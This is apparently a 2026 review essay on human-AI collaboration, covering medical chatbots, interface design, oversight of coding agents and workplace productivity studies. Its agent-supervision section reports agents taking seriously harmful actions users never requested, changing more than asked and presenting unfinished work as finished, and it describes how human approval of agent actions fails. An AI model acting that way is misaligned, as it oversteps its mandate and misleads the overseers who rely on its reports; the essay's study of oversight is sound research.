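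Human strengths that depend on AI's current limits give little reason to expect that a person with AI will keep doing better than either alone. Margondai and colleagues list several such strengths, including handling long projects and unfamiliar problems. In a comparison they cite, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on AI research tasks when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. They also report that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months, so a human lead on long tasks is unlikely to last.

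The advantage of combining a person with AI is more likely to last when the person has information the AI lacks. In chess, both can see the whole board. A radiology AI has access to the scan and perhaps the medical record, but not to what the patient said on the way to the scanner. Madras and colleagues assumed that the person would have information the model lacks, for example because a doctor can order more tests. If 5% of diagnoses depend on facts that never reach the AI, improving the model won't supply those facts.

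When hospital staff know things about a patient that the AI doesn't, the hospital could fix some of the problem by giving the AI the missing facts, for instance by recording conversations with patients. Staff would still contribute by asking questions, examining the patient and noticing what is worth writing down, but they would not need to make the final decision. People's extra information is therefore a good reason to keep them involved, but a weaker reason to let them overrule the AI.

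Accountability is a reason to give people the final decision. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defends complementarity, in which a person with AI does better than either alone, as a goal where people remain accountable for decisions. It treats a record of complementarity as evidence that a particular way of working with AI is reliable. Such a record helps a patient or a court decide whether to trust a result, but it loses value when the developer replaces the model.

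But being accountable doesn't make a person more accurate. If the radiologist correctly settles 70% of her disagreements with the 95%-accurate system, giving her the final decision adds about three errors per 100 scans. A society might accept extra errors in criminal sentencing, where people may feel entitled to a human judge. They are harder to justify when they are missed blood clots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that keeping a person in the loop for ceremony should not be the aim in research.

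Complementarity may last longest in open-ended work. People and AI can contribute different parts, as with the treatment plans, and the right result often depends on what someone wants. An AI could become better than any architect at designing houses and still need to ask the family whether they would prefer a bigger kitchen or a garden. The family may not know until they have seen a few designs, so they would have to work with the AI to find out. Experiments that score answers against a fixed key can't measure what people contribute this way, and about 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis came from decision tasks with a fixed set of options.

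## How do communication and interface design change the result?

Before an AI's advice can affect a decision, a person has to describe the problem, the AI has to answer, and the person has to judge the answer and act on it. A radiology system doesn't need a description because it receives the scan directly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention, and may not know which ones matter. A mistake at any step can lead to a bad decision, so people can do badly with an AI that is very accurate when tested alone.

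### Where the information gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports an Oxford-led experiment that measured these losses. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

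When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them, which was about the same as the control group.

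The transcripts show where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Users then named one in their final answers only about half as often as the chatbots had, a larger drop than the first. Llama 3 was the best of the three models alone but not in conversation, although the differences in conversation could be due to chance.

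Part of the early loss came from what users left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

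The later loss occurred when users judged the chatbots' answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

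The experiment has two limitations. Its participants described made-up illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms differently, as the Stanford researcher Ethan Goh pointed out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. It also used models from 2024, and OpenAI told CNA that its newer ones are much better at health questions. One of the researchers replied, in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that tests of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

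Those newer tests mostly examine the AI without a human user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognized strokes, but for a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, usually toward less urgent care, when a relative or friend in the description played down the symptoms. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the test on other models and attributed some of the failure to how the test posed its questions.

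It is still unclear whether people do better with newer chatbots. The closest thing to a repeat is a trial in China with 6,360 participants, which compared a language model with ordinary internet searches. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered it as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

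### Letting the AI ask the questions

Doctors ask questions because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and the answers are often enough for a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. Andrew Bean argued in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that chatbots should also ask questions, so that users don't have to craft the perfect one themselves. According to OpenAI, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as an earlier version.

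Chatbots diagnose more accurately when they ask users about their symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user. The researchers compared the chatbots' lists of five possible diagnoses with what participants' own doctors had told them. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. It made little difference whether the chatbot used the standard questions that medical students learn or chose its own.

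In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people also preferred a chatbot that asked them for more context. The 130 participants discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with an ordinary one, and rated the one that asked as more helpful and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, participants valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

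Neither Google study measured what users decided afterward, and an experiment with everyday decisions suggests a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people tasks such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a smart lock installation. Each task had a list of requirements, and two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

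| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent less time checking. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad answers, which indicates how well people told them apart, only rose from 22 to 24 percentage points. The questions mainly made people more willing to accept the answer that followed, whether it was good or bad.

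Some of this was reasonable, because without the questions the assistant had to guess people's preferences, which gave them more reason to ask for changes. But Zheng and colleagues also compared mistakes within the group that had answered questions. People in this group accepted the plan 60% of the time when the mistake was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out the mistake less often, 23% of the time compared with 37%. The faulty part still followed the preference they had just stated, and they may have taken this as a sign that the rest of that part was right.

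Asking the user questions can therefore give the AI better information but make the user less careful. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for medical symptoms, because the gain in accuracy was large. It is less worthwhile when the AI already has most of the facts and the user's main job is to catch its mistakes.

### Why explanations raise agreement

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, tested whether people judge an AI's answers better when it explains them, as a radiologist might if she could see why it suspects a clot. Participants answered law school admission questions and judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with its advice, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not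 it was right.

An AI can produce an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A heat map over a false alarm looks much like one over a real clot. To tell them apart, the radiologist has to examine the scan herself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her. If she is busy, seeing an explanation may reassure her even if it tells her little.

Accepting more of an AI's answers, right or wrong, can still raise average accuracy. The earlier radiologist reads 86 of 100 scans correctly with an AI that reads 90 correctly. If an explanation makes her five percentage points more likely to accept any answer, she gains 4.5 scans from the AI's 90 correct readings and loses 0.5 from its ten wrong ones, so her score rises to 90. The hospital would see a clear improvement, but she is no better at spotting the AI's errors, and the team only matches the AI alone. If the AI were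 right half the time, the same explanation would not change her average accuracy.

Research on chatbots has found a similar pattern. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Zheng and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Sources help because they let people check an answer against something the AI didn't write. But people have to open them, and participants in the apartment and smart-lock experiment did so for fewer than half of the answers. Kim and colleagues also found that both explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

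Some users can't judge an answer even if they read it carefully. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The physicians clearly distinguished better chatbots from worse ones, while the laypeople rated them all about equally highly. The groups were tiny, but the result fits the Oxford experiment, in which users barely improved on the chatbot's mixture of right and wrong suggestions.

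### Stating uncertainty

An AI can also show how likely it is to be right. This helps most when its confidence differs from case to case. In the earlier example of clear and blurred scans, a radiologist who knew only the AI's overall accuracy of 88% would do best to follow it on every scan. If it showed its confidence beside each scan, she could follow it on the clear ones and use her own judgment on the blurred ones, which would raise the team's accuracy to 92%.

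This requires the AI's stated confidence to match its real accuracy, and the radiologist to know how accurate she is. A language model often expresses uncertainty in words instead, such as "I'm not sure, but". Earlier research cited by Zheng and colleagues found that first-person phrases like this can make people rely less on the answer. That is useful if the phrase appears mainly with wrong answers. If a developer adds it to every answer to be safe, users will also reject more right answers, or learn to ignore the phrase.

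### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. The interface might ask users for their own answer first, make them wait for the AI's advice, or show it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these three designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

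Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice works because they can then compare the two. A radiologist who has already written "no clot" will notice that the AI's result differs and has to decide why. If she sees the AI's alert first, she may look only for evidence that supports it.

But people who commit to an answer may also defend it too stubbornly, as doctors may have done in four of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed. Suppose forcing raises the radiologist's chance of correcting the AI when it is wrong from 32% to 52%, but lowers her chance of ending up right when the AI is right from 92% to 89%. With the AI that is right on 90 of 100 scans, she gains two correct readings and loses 2.7, so forcing reduces her overreliance but also her accuracy. With an AI that is right on 60, she would gain eight and lose 1.8.

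Cognitive forcing is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong or when following a wrong answer would be especially harmful. As AI becomes more accurate, forcing is harder to justify by its immediate results, but it may still be worth using if it helps people learn or keep their skills.

Cognitive forcing is also hard to sell. The questions in the study by Zheng and colleagues saved people time and pleased them but made them less careful, and cognitive forcing has roughly the opposite effects. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction will tend to keep the questions and drop the forcing. This is one of the better arguments for public research on interfaces, because the company's own tests could make the worse design look better.

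### Taking back control

Some AI systems act on their own and need a person only when something goes wrong. The person then has to regain situation awareness quickly. Suppose a car driving itself at 110 km/h warns its driver ten seconds before handing over control. The car travels about 300 meters in that time. The driver has to look up and see that a lane is closed, realize that the car can no longer track the road markings, and predict that it will keep drifting toward the barrier. If this takes 15 seconds, the driver is in control for about 150 meters before understanding the situation.

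Besides giving the warning earlier, designers can shorten the time the driver needs to respond. A display that shows the closed lane and the car's intended path helps the driver understand the situation faster than an alarm that says only "take over." Neither an earlier warning nor a better display helps much if the AI fails without detecting the failure, so the driver also needs some reason to keep watching.

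Teams keep track of events partly by talking to each other, and using an AI can interrupt this. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomized trial in which teams of students treated simulated emergencies with or without a language model. Teams with the model were no faster or more accurate. They often stopped to consult it or read its output, talked to each other less and received lower scores for teamwork. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. The students had not been trained to use the model as a team, so results might be better in a hospital that assigned one person to consult the AI and report back.

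### Supervising agents that work for hours

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, changing the code and running tests. A software developer may leave one working for hours. The developer rarely faces a ten-second emergency but has far more to catch up on when the agent stops. Many agents also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Most watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). But 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely.

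Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

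Time pressure is one cause. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using one. Supervision is also demanding. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were reviewing code they hadn't written and tracking changes across files and sessions. Developers do both to rebuild their situation awareness after the agent has done the work.

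These are developers' own accounts, but usage records support them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the requests may be safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

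An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised that to only 943, or 89.6%, because they rejected just six commands that the check had allowed.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, and they might protect their own projects more carefully. Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so part of that difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing.

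Users seem to supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study described by Blockchain News, new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. This could be better supervision or just less of it, depending on whether they interrupt at the right moments, which the figures don't measure.

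### Which designs help

People give more thought to some requests than to others. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, but developers can also judge it more easily because they know what they wanted. Judging a single command may require knowing what the agent did in the previous 20 steps.

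Showing people exactly what will change may help for the same reason. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to let through several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. This is only a correlation, and cautious developers may be more likely both to inspect changes and to block risky actions. Developers often said they would give agents more freedom if there were limits on what an agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing and a way to undo it. Undo is especially valuable because it still works after someone has approved an action by mistake.

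Asking less often should also help, because people pay less attention as they get more requests. Under the earlier rule for interruptions, the fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% means that a mistake would have to be more than three times as likely to justify asking.

*Hedwig* (2026) proposes a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's responses, with stricter oversight for some files and actions than for others. Adapting to each developer would fit the survey's finding that the freedom developers give their agents varies far more between individuals than between kinds of work. But if a developer approves requests out of habit, the agent could infer that they don't want to be asked. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish careful approvals from reflexive ones, for example by how long the developer looked at the request.

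### Design faults or limits of attention?

Researchers and companies disagree about how far better design can fix this. Bean holds the chatbot responsible for asking for the information it needs. On this view, users fail because the system gives them a task they can't do well, and a better system would give them a different task. Anthropic has in effect taken the other side for routine permission requests. It concluded that people stop reading them and handed most of the checking to software, although it still advises developers to review high-stakes changes themselves.

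The case for better design is strongest when people are supplying information. People know their own symptoms but don't know which ones to mention, so a chatbot that asks about them gets better results, without requiring people to be more vigilant.

The case that interface design has limits is strongest where people watch for rare errors. Bainbridge described this problem in control rooms in 1983, and warnings and good intentions have done little to help developers with it since. Better displays might slow the decline in attention over a long session. But if a person must approve hundreds of safe actions to catch one dangerous one, the surest remedy is to give them fewer actions to approve.

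Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, may have assumed that a test environment was safe, or may have carried over a habit of approving requests from their everyday work. An experiment could separate these causes by showing testers one request per session, with a plain description of what the command would delete or expose. If most of them then rejected it, the old prompt was the problem. If most still approved it, agencies and companies that rely on human approval would need another safeguard.

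## Does AI assistance make workers more productive, and who gains?

Most experiments on human-AI collaboration use short problems with known answers, but employers want to know whether AI helps staff get more done over months of ordinary work. A rise in productivity, or output per hour of work, from using AI is a form of augmentation. Records of finished work are the best evidence of such a rise. Many of the newest figures come from workers' own estimates or AI companies' reports about themselves, which are less reliable.

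### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a business software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

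The researchers estimated that the assistant raised output by 0.30 resolved chats an hour, or 15%. Only two people trained staff to use it, so members of the same team started at different times, and the researchers could compare the change in each worker's output with the change among colleagues who did not yet have it. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by workers who never got it. That gap overstates the assistant's effect because the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, and people improve with practice anyway.

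Chats became about 9% shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed on average, so the extra speed did not come from careless work. The study can't test for complementarity because the assistant never answered customers by itself.

Less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most from the assistant. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and solved a slightly smaller share of problems. New workers who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 chats an hour after two months, while workers without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

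Novices probably gained most because the assistant passed on what the best workers did. Its developers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. A simple model shows why this helps some people more than others. Suppose a worker's own replies have quality h, the assistant's suggestions have quality s, and the worker follows a fraction a of them. The average quality of the replies is then

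h + a(s − h),

so the assistant changes it by a(s − h). Workers in the study followed 38% of suggestions on average. If the suggestions are worth 80 points out of 100, a novice whose own replies are worth 60 gains about 8 points, and an expert whose replies are worth 85 loses about 2. With a better assistant, at 95 points, both would gain, but the novice would still gain more.

The expert could avoid the loss by using only suggestions better than her own replies, but checking each one takes effort. Top workers in the study, like everyone else, followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been choosing the less tiring option.

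The best workers therefore gained little from a tool trained on their own work. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so it is unclear whether anyone earned more. Workers did benefit in other ways. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new workers quit.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI improved the conversations but did not solve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. A company that measured only how pleasant or quick its chats were could mistake this for a success.

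### Consultants and product developers

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with GPT-4 or without AI. On 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and planning how to sell it, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Those who had scored below average on an earlier test improved by 43%, and the rest by 17%.

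The researchers also designed a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The notes contained details that changed the meaning of the numbers. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

The "jagged frontier" in the title means that two tasks can look equally hard to a person even though AI can do only one of them. A consultant who has received good answers all week has little reason to expect a bad one. A current model would probably handle the brand problem, but overreliance remains a risk wherever people can't tell which tasks are beyond the AI.

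On tasks that suited the AI, the gap between weaker and stronger consultants narrowed, as it had among the support workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note the same pattern in experiments on professional writing, a law school exam and a programming exercise.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could substitute for a colleague. In the experiment, 776 employees of the household products company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical specialists mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial specialists mostly commercial ones, but with AI both proposed a mixture.

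The AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from another department would have brought. But judges rated the proposals, and a highly rated proposal can still fail in the shops. A company that split up the pairs in response would also lose whatever the two specialists learn from each other over the years, which a short experiment can't measure.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

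In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task, with or without three AI features. AI cut the time by about 21%, though the margin of error was wide. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI, an early hint that novices don't always gain the most.

A year later, researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that AI slowed programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one.

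Tasks took the programmers 19% longer on average with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown, including the size of the projects and their high quality standards. The programmers also knew their code very well, so their h in the model above was high and they had little to gain from suggestions. They may have misjudged their speed because waiting for AI and reading its output feels easier than writing code, even when it takes longer.

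The result applies to tools from the first half of 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, which covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
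| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates point to a speedup, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the ban.

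An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if workers don't submit the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The true saving is 18.5%, but if she submits only the 70, the experiment will measure 5%.

The data give some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. Programmers presumably expected AI to help even more on the tasks that never reached the experiment.

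Task times are also hard to measure because people now leave an agent running while they do something else. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI either for every task or for none.

### What scientists and office workers report

Surveys are quicker than experiments and cover far more occupations. In 2026, OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists about AI and their research. The scientists estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, and that coming up with ideas would have taken twice as long without it, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*. The respondents used ChatGPT, so the survey was unlikely to include people who had given up on it.

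Producing ideas faster does not necessarily speed up research, because testing them may become the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory that can run four experiments a month starts getting 20 good ideas a month instead of five. Its scientists save hours on each idea, but it still runs only four experiments. The laboratory gains only if the scientists use AI to pick better ideas or spend the saved hours on experiments.

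About 45% of the scientists also said having to check or correct ChatGPT's answers limited its usefulness, and office workers describe a similar burden. Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 people by the Work AI Institute, which the AI company Glean sponsors. Respondents said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours doesn't already account for that time, the real saving is under five hours. While 75% of individuals reported higher productivity, only 13% of organizations had seen significant business gains.

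Some of the missing gain may be work that moved to someone else. In one example from the survey report, a junior engineer called Robin submitted thousands of lines of faulty AI-written code, which a senior engineer who was already behind on a deadline had to untangle. A count of Robin's output would have shown a large increase. Robin also struggled to explain the code, and 41% of respondents said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked.

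Even accurate estimates of speed can exaggerate the benefit. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in half an hour that would have taken eight hours by hand. That is 16 times as fast, but she would not have built it without AI, and it may be worth only an hour of her time. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI instead of how much faster they worked. This is a better question, but people who misjudge their speed by 39 percentage points could easily misjudge the value of their work too.

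### What the AI laboratories report about themselves

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone, so their own research shows what may happen elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. AI can do much more than it could in the experiment with consultants, but its abilities are still uneven. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, compared with 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

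These figures come from OpenAI's own measurements, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that researchers choose what to delegate, so part of the rise in success rates may reflect researchers learning to avoid giving agents hopeless tasks rather than an improved model.

People still did much of the thinking. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they identified for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said an idea began to work only after the agent suggested a change. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents are still weak at planning experiments and judging research, and that work they present as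 finished can need substantial correction.

Google DeepMind reported more modest results in October. It found no significant speedup in its AI progress, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI helping to build better AI was driving the recent leap in its models. Things may have changed in a month, but the October figures are better evidence than a remark in an interview about how well the company is doing.

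The companies' figures for code are the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. Other METR staff disagree. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code amounts to less than three times as much work.

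Epoch AI, a research organization, tried to avoid this problem by having three AI models judge how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. That is hard to explain without a real gain in output, although some of the changes may not have been worth making by hand.

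### Do novices still gain most when agents do the work?

The support workers' assistant offered a reply that a novice could send unchanged. An agent takes on the whole task, while the person gives instructions and reviews the result. Managing usually takes experience, but Paul Leonardi, who co-wrote the survey of office workers, told the Los Angeles Times that companies now expect ordinary employees to act as managers.

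A short calculation shows when delegating saves time. Let W be the hours a person would need to do the task, r the hours she needs to instruct the agent and check its work, and p the probability that it succeeds. If it fails, she does the task herself, so delegating takes r + (1 − p)W hours on average. This is less than W only if

r < pW.

At OpenAI's success rates, delegating a three-hour task saved time only if instructing the AI and checking its work took less than about 40 minutes in March or 80 minutes in October.

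Inexperienced workers take longer both to do a task (W) and to instruct the agent and check its work (r). Suppose an expert needs three hours for the task and half an hour to instruct and check. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating saves her about 50 minutes on average. A novice who needs six hours for the task and three hours to instruct and check loses about 15 minutes by delegating. The novice can save time by skipping the check, but then someone else has to find the mistakes, as happened with Robin's code. If agents succeeded 95% of the time, the novice would save 2.7 hours and the expert about 2.4, so the expert's advantage may be temporary.

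There is little direct evidence on whether senior or junior staff gain more from agents, because the published figures mostly compare heavy users with light ones. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, and the gap was growing. But heavy users may have projects that suit agents, and higher spending does not necessarily mean higher output. The programmers in METR's second experiment had a median of ten years' experience and probably gained from newer tools, but METR had no beginners to compare them with. It is reasonable to expect experts to gain more from agents than they did from older assistants, but this evidence does not show that they now gain more than novices.

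### When the tool stops working

These gains don't settle whether AI deskills people, because they were measured while people were using the tool. The customer support study is unusual in also having some evidence on unassisted performance. The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during major outages with the same workers' chats before they had the assistant. The chats during outages were about 15% to 25% shorter, whereas workers who had come to depend on the assistant should have been slower than before. Workers who had used it for only a month improved little, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

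This suggests that workers learn from the assistant. A worker who tries a suggested question and sees that it quickly reveals the problem can ask it without the assistant next time. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* cites the outages as evidence that the assistant did not deskill the workforce.

That conclusion is plausible for novices but too broad to cover all workers. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems during outages. Chats shortened more during outages than when the assistant was working, which would be odd if the two sets of chats were alike. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether workers solved the problem. Most importantly, novices had little skill to lose. The top performers were most at risk of deskilling, and an average over all workers could hide a decline among them.

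The experiments with consultants, product developers and Google engineers all had comparison groups that worked without AI, but none tested people who had lost access to it after relying on it for months. Researchers have tested programmers without AI after they used it to learn a new library, but that measures learning rather than whether people keep skills they already have.

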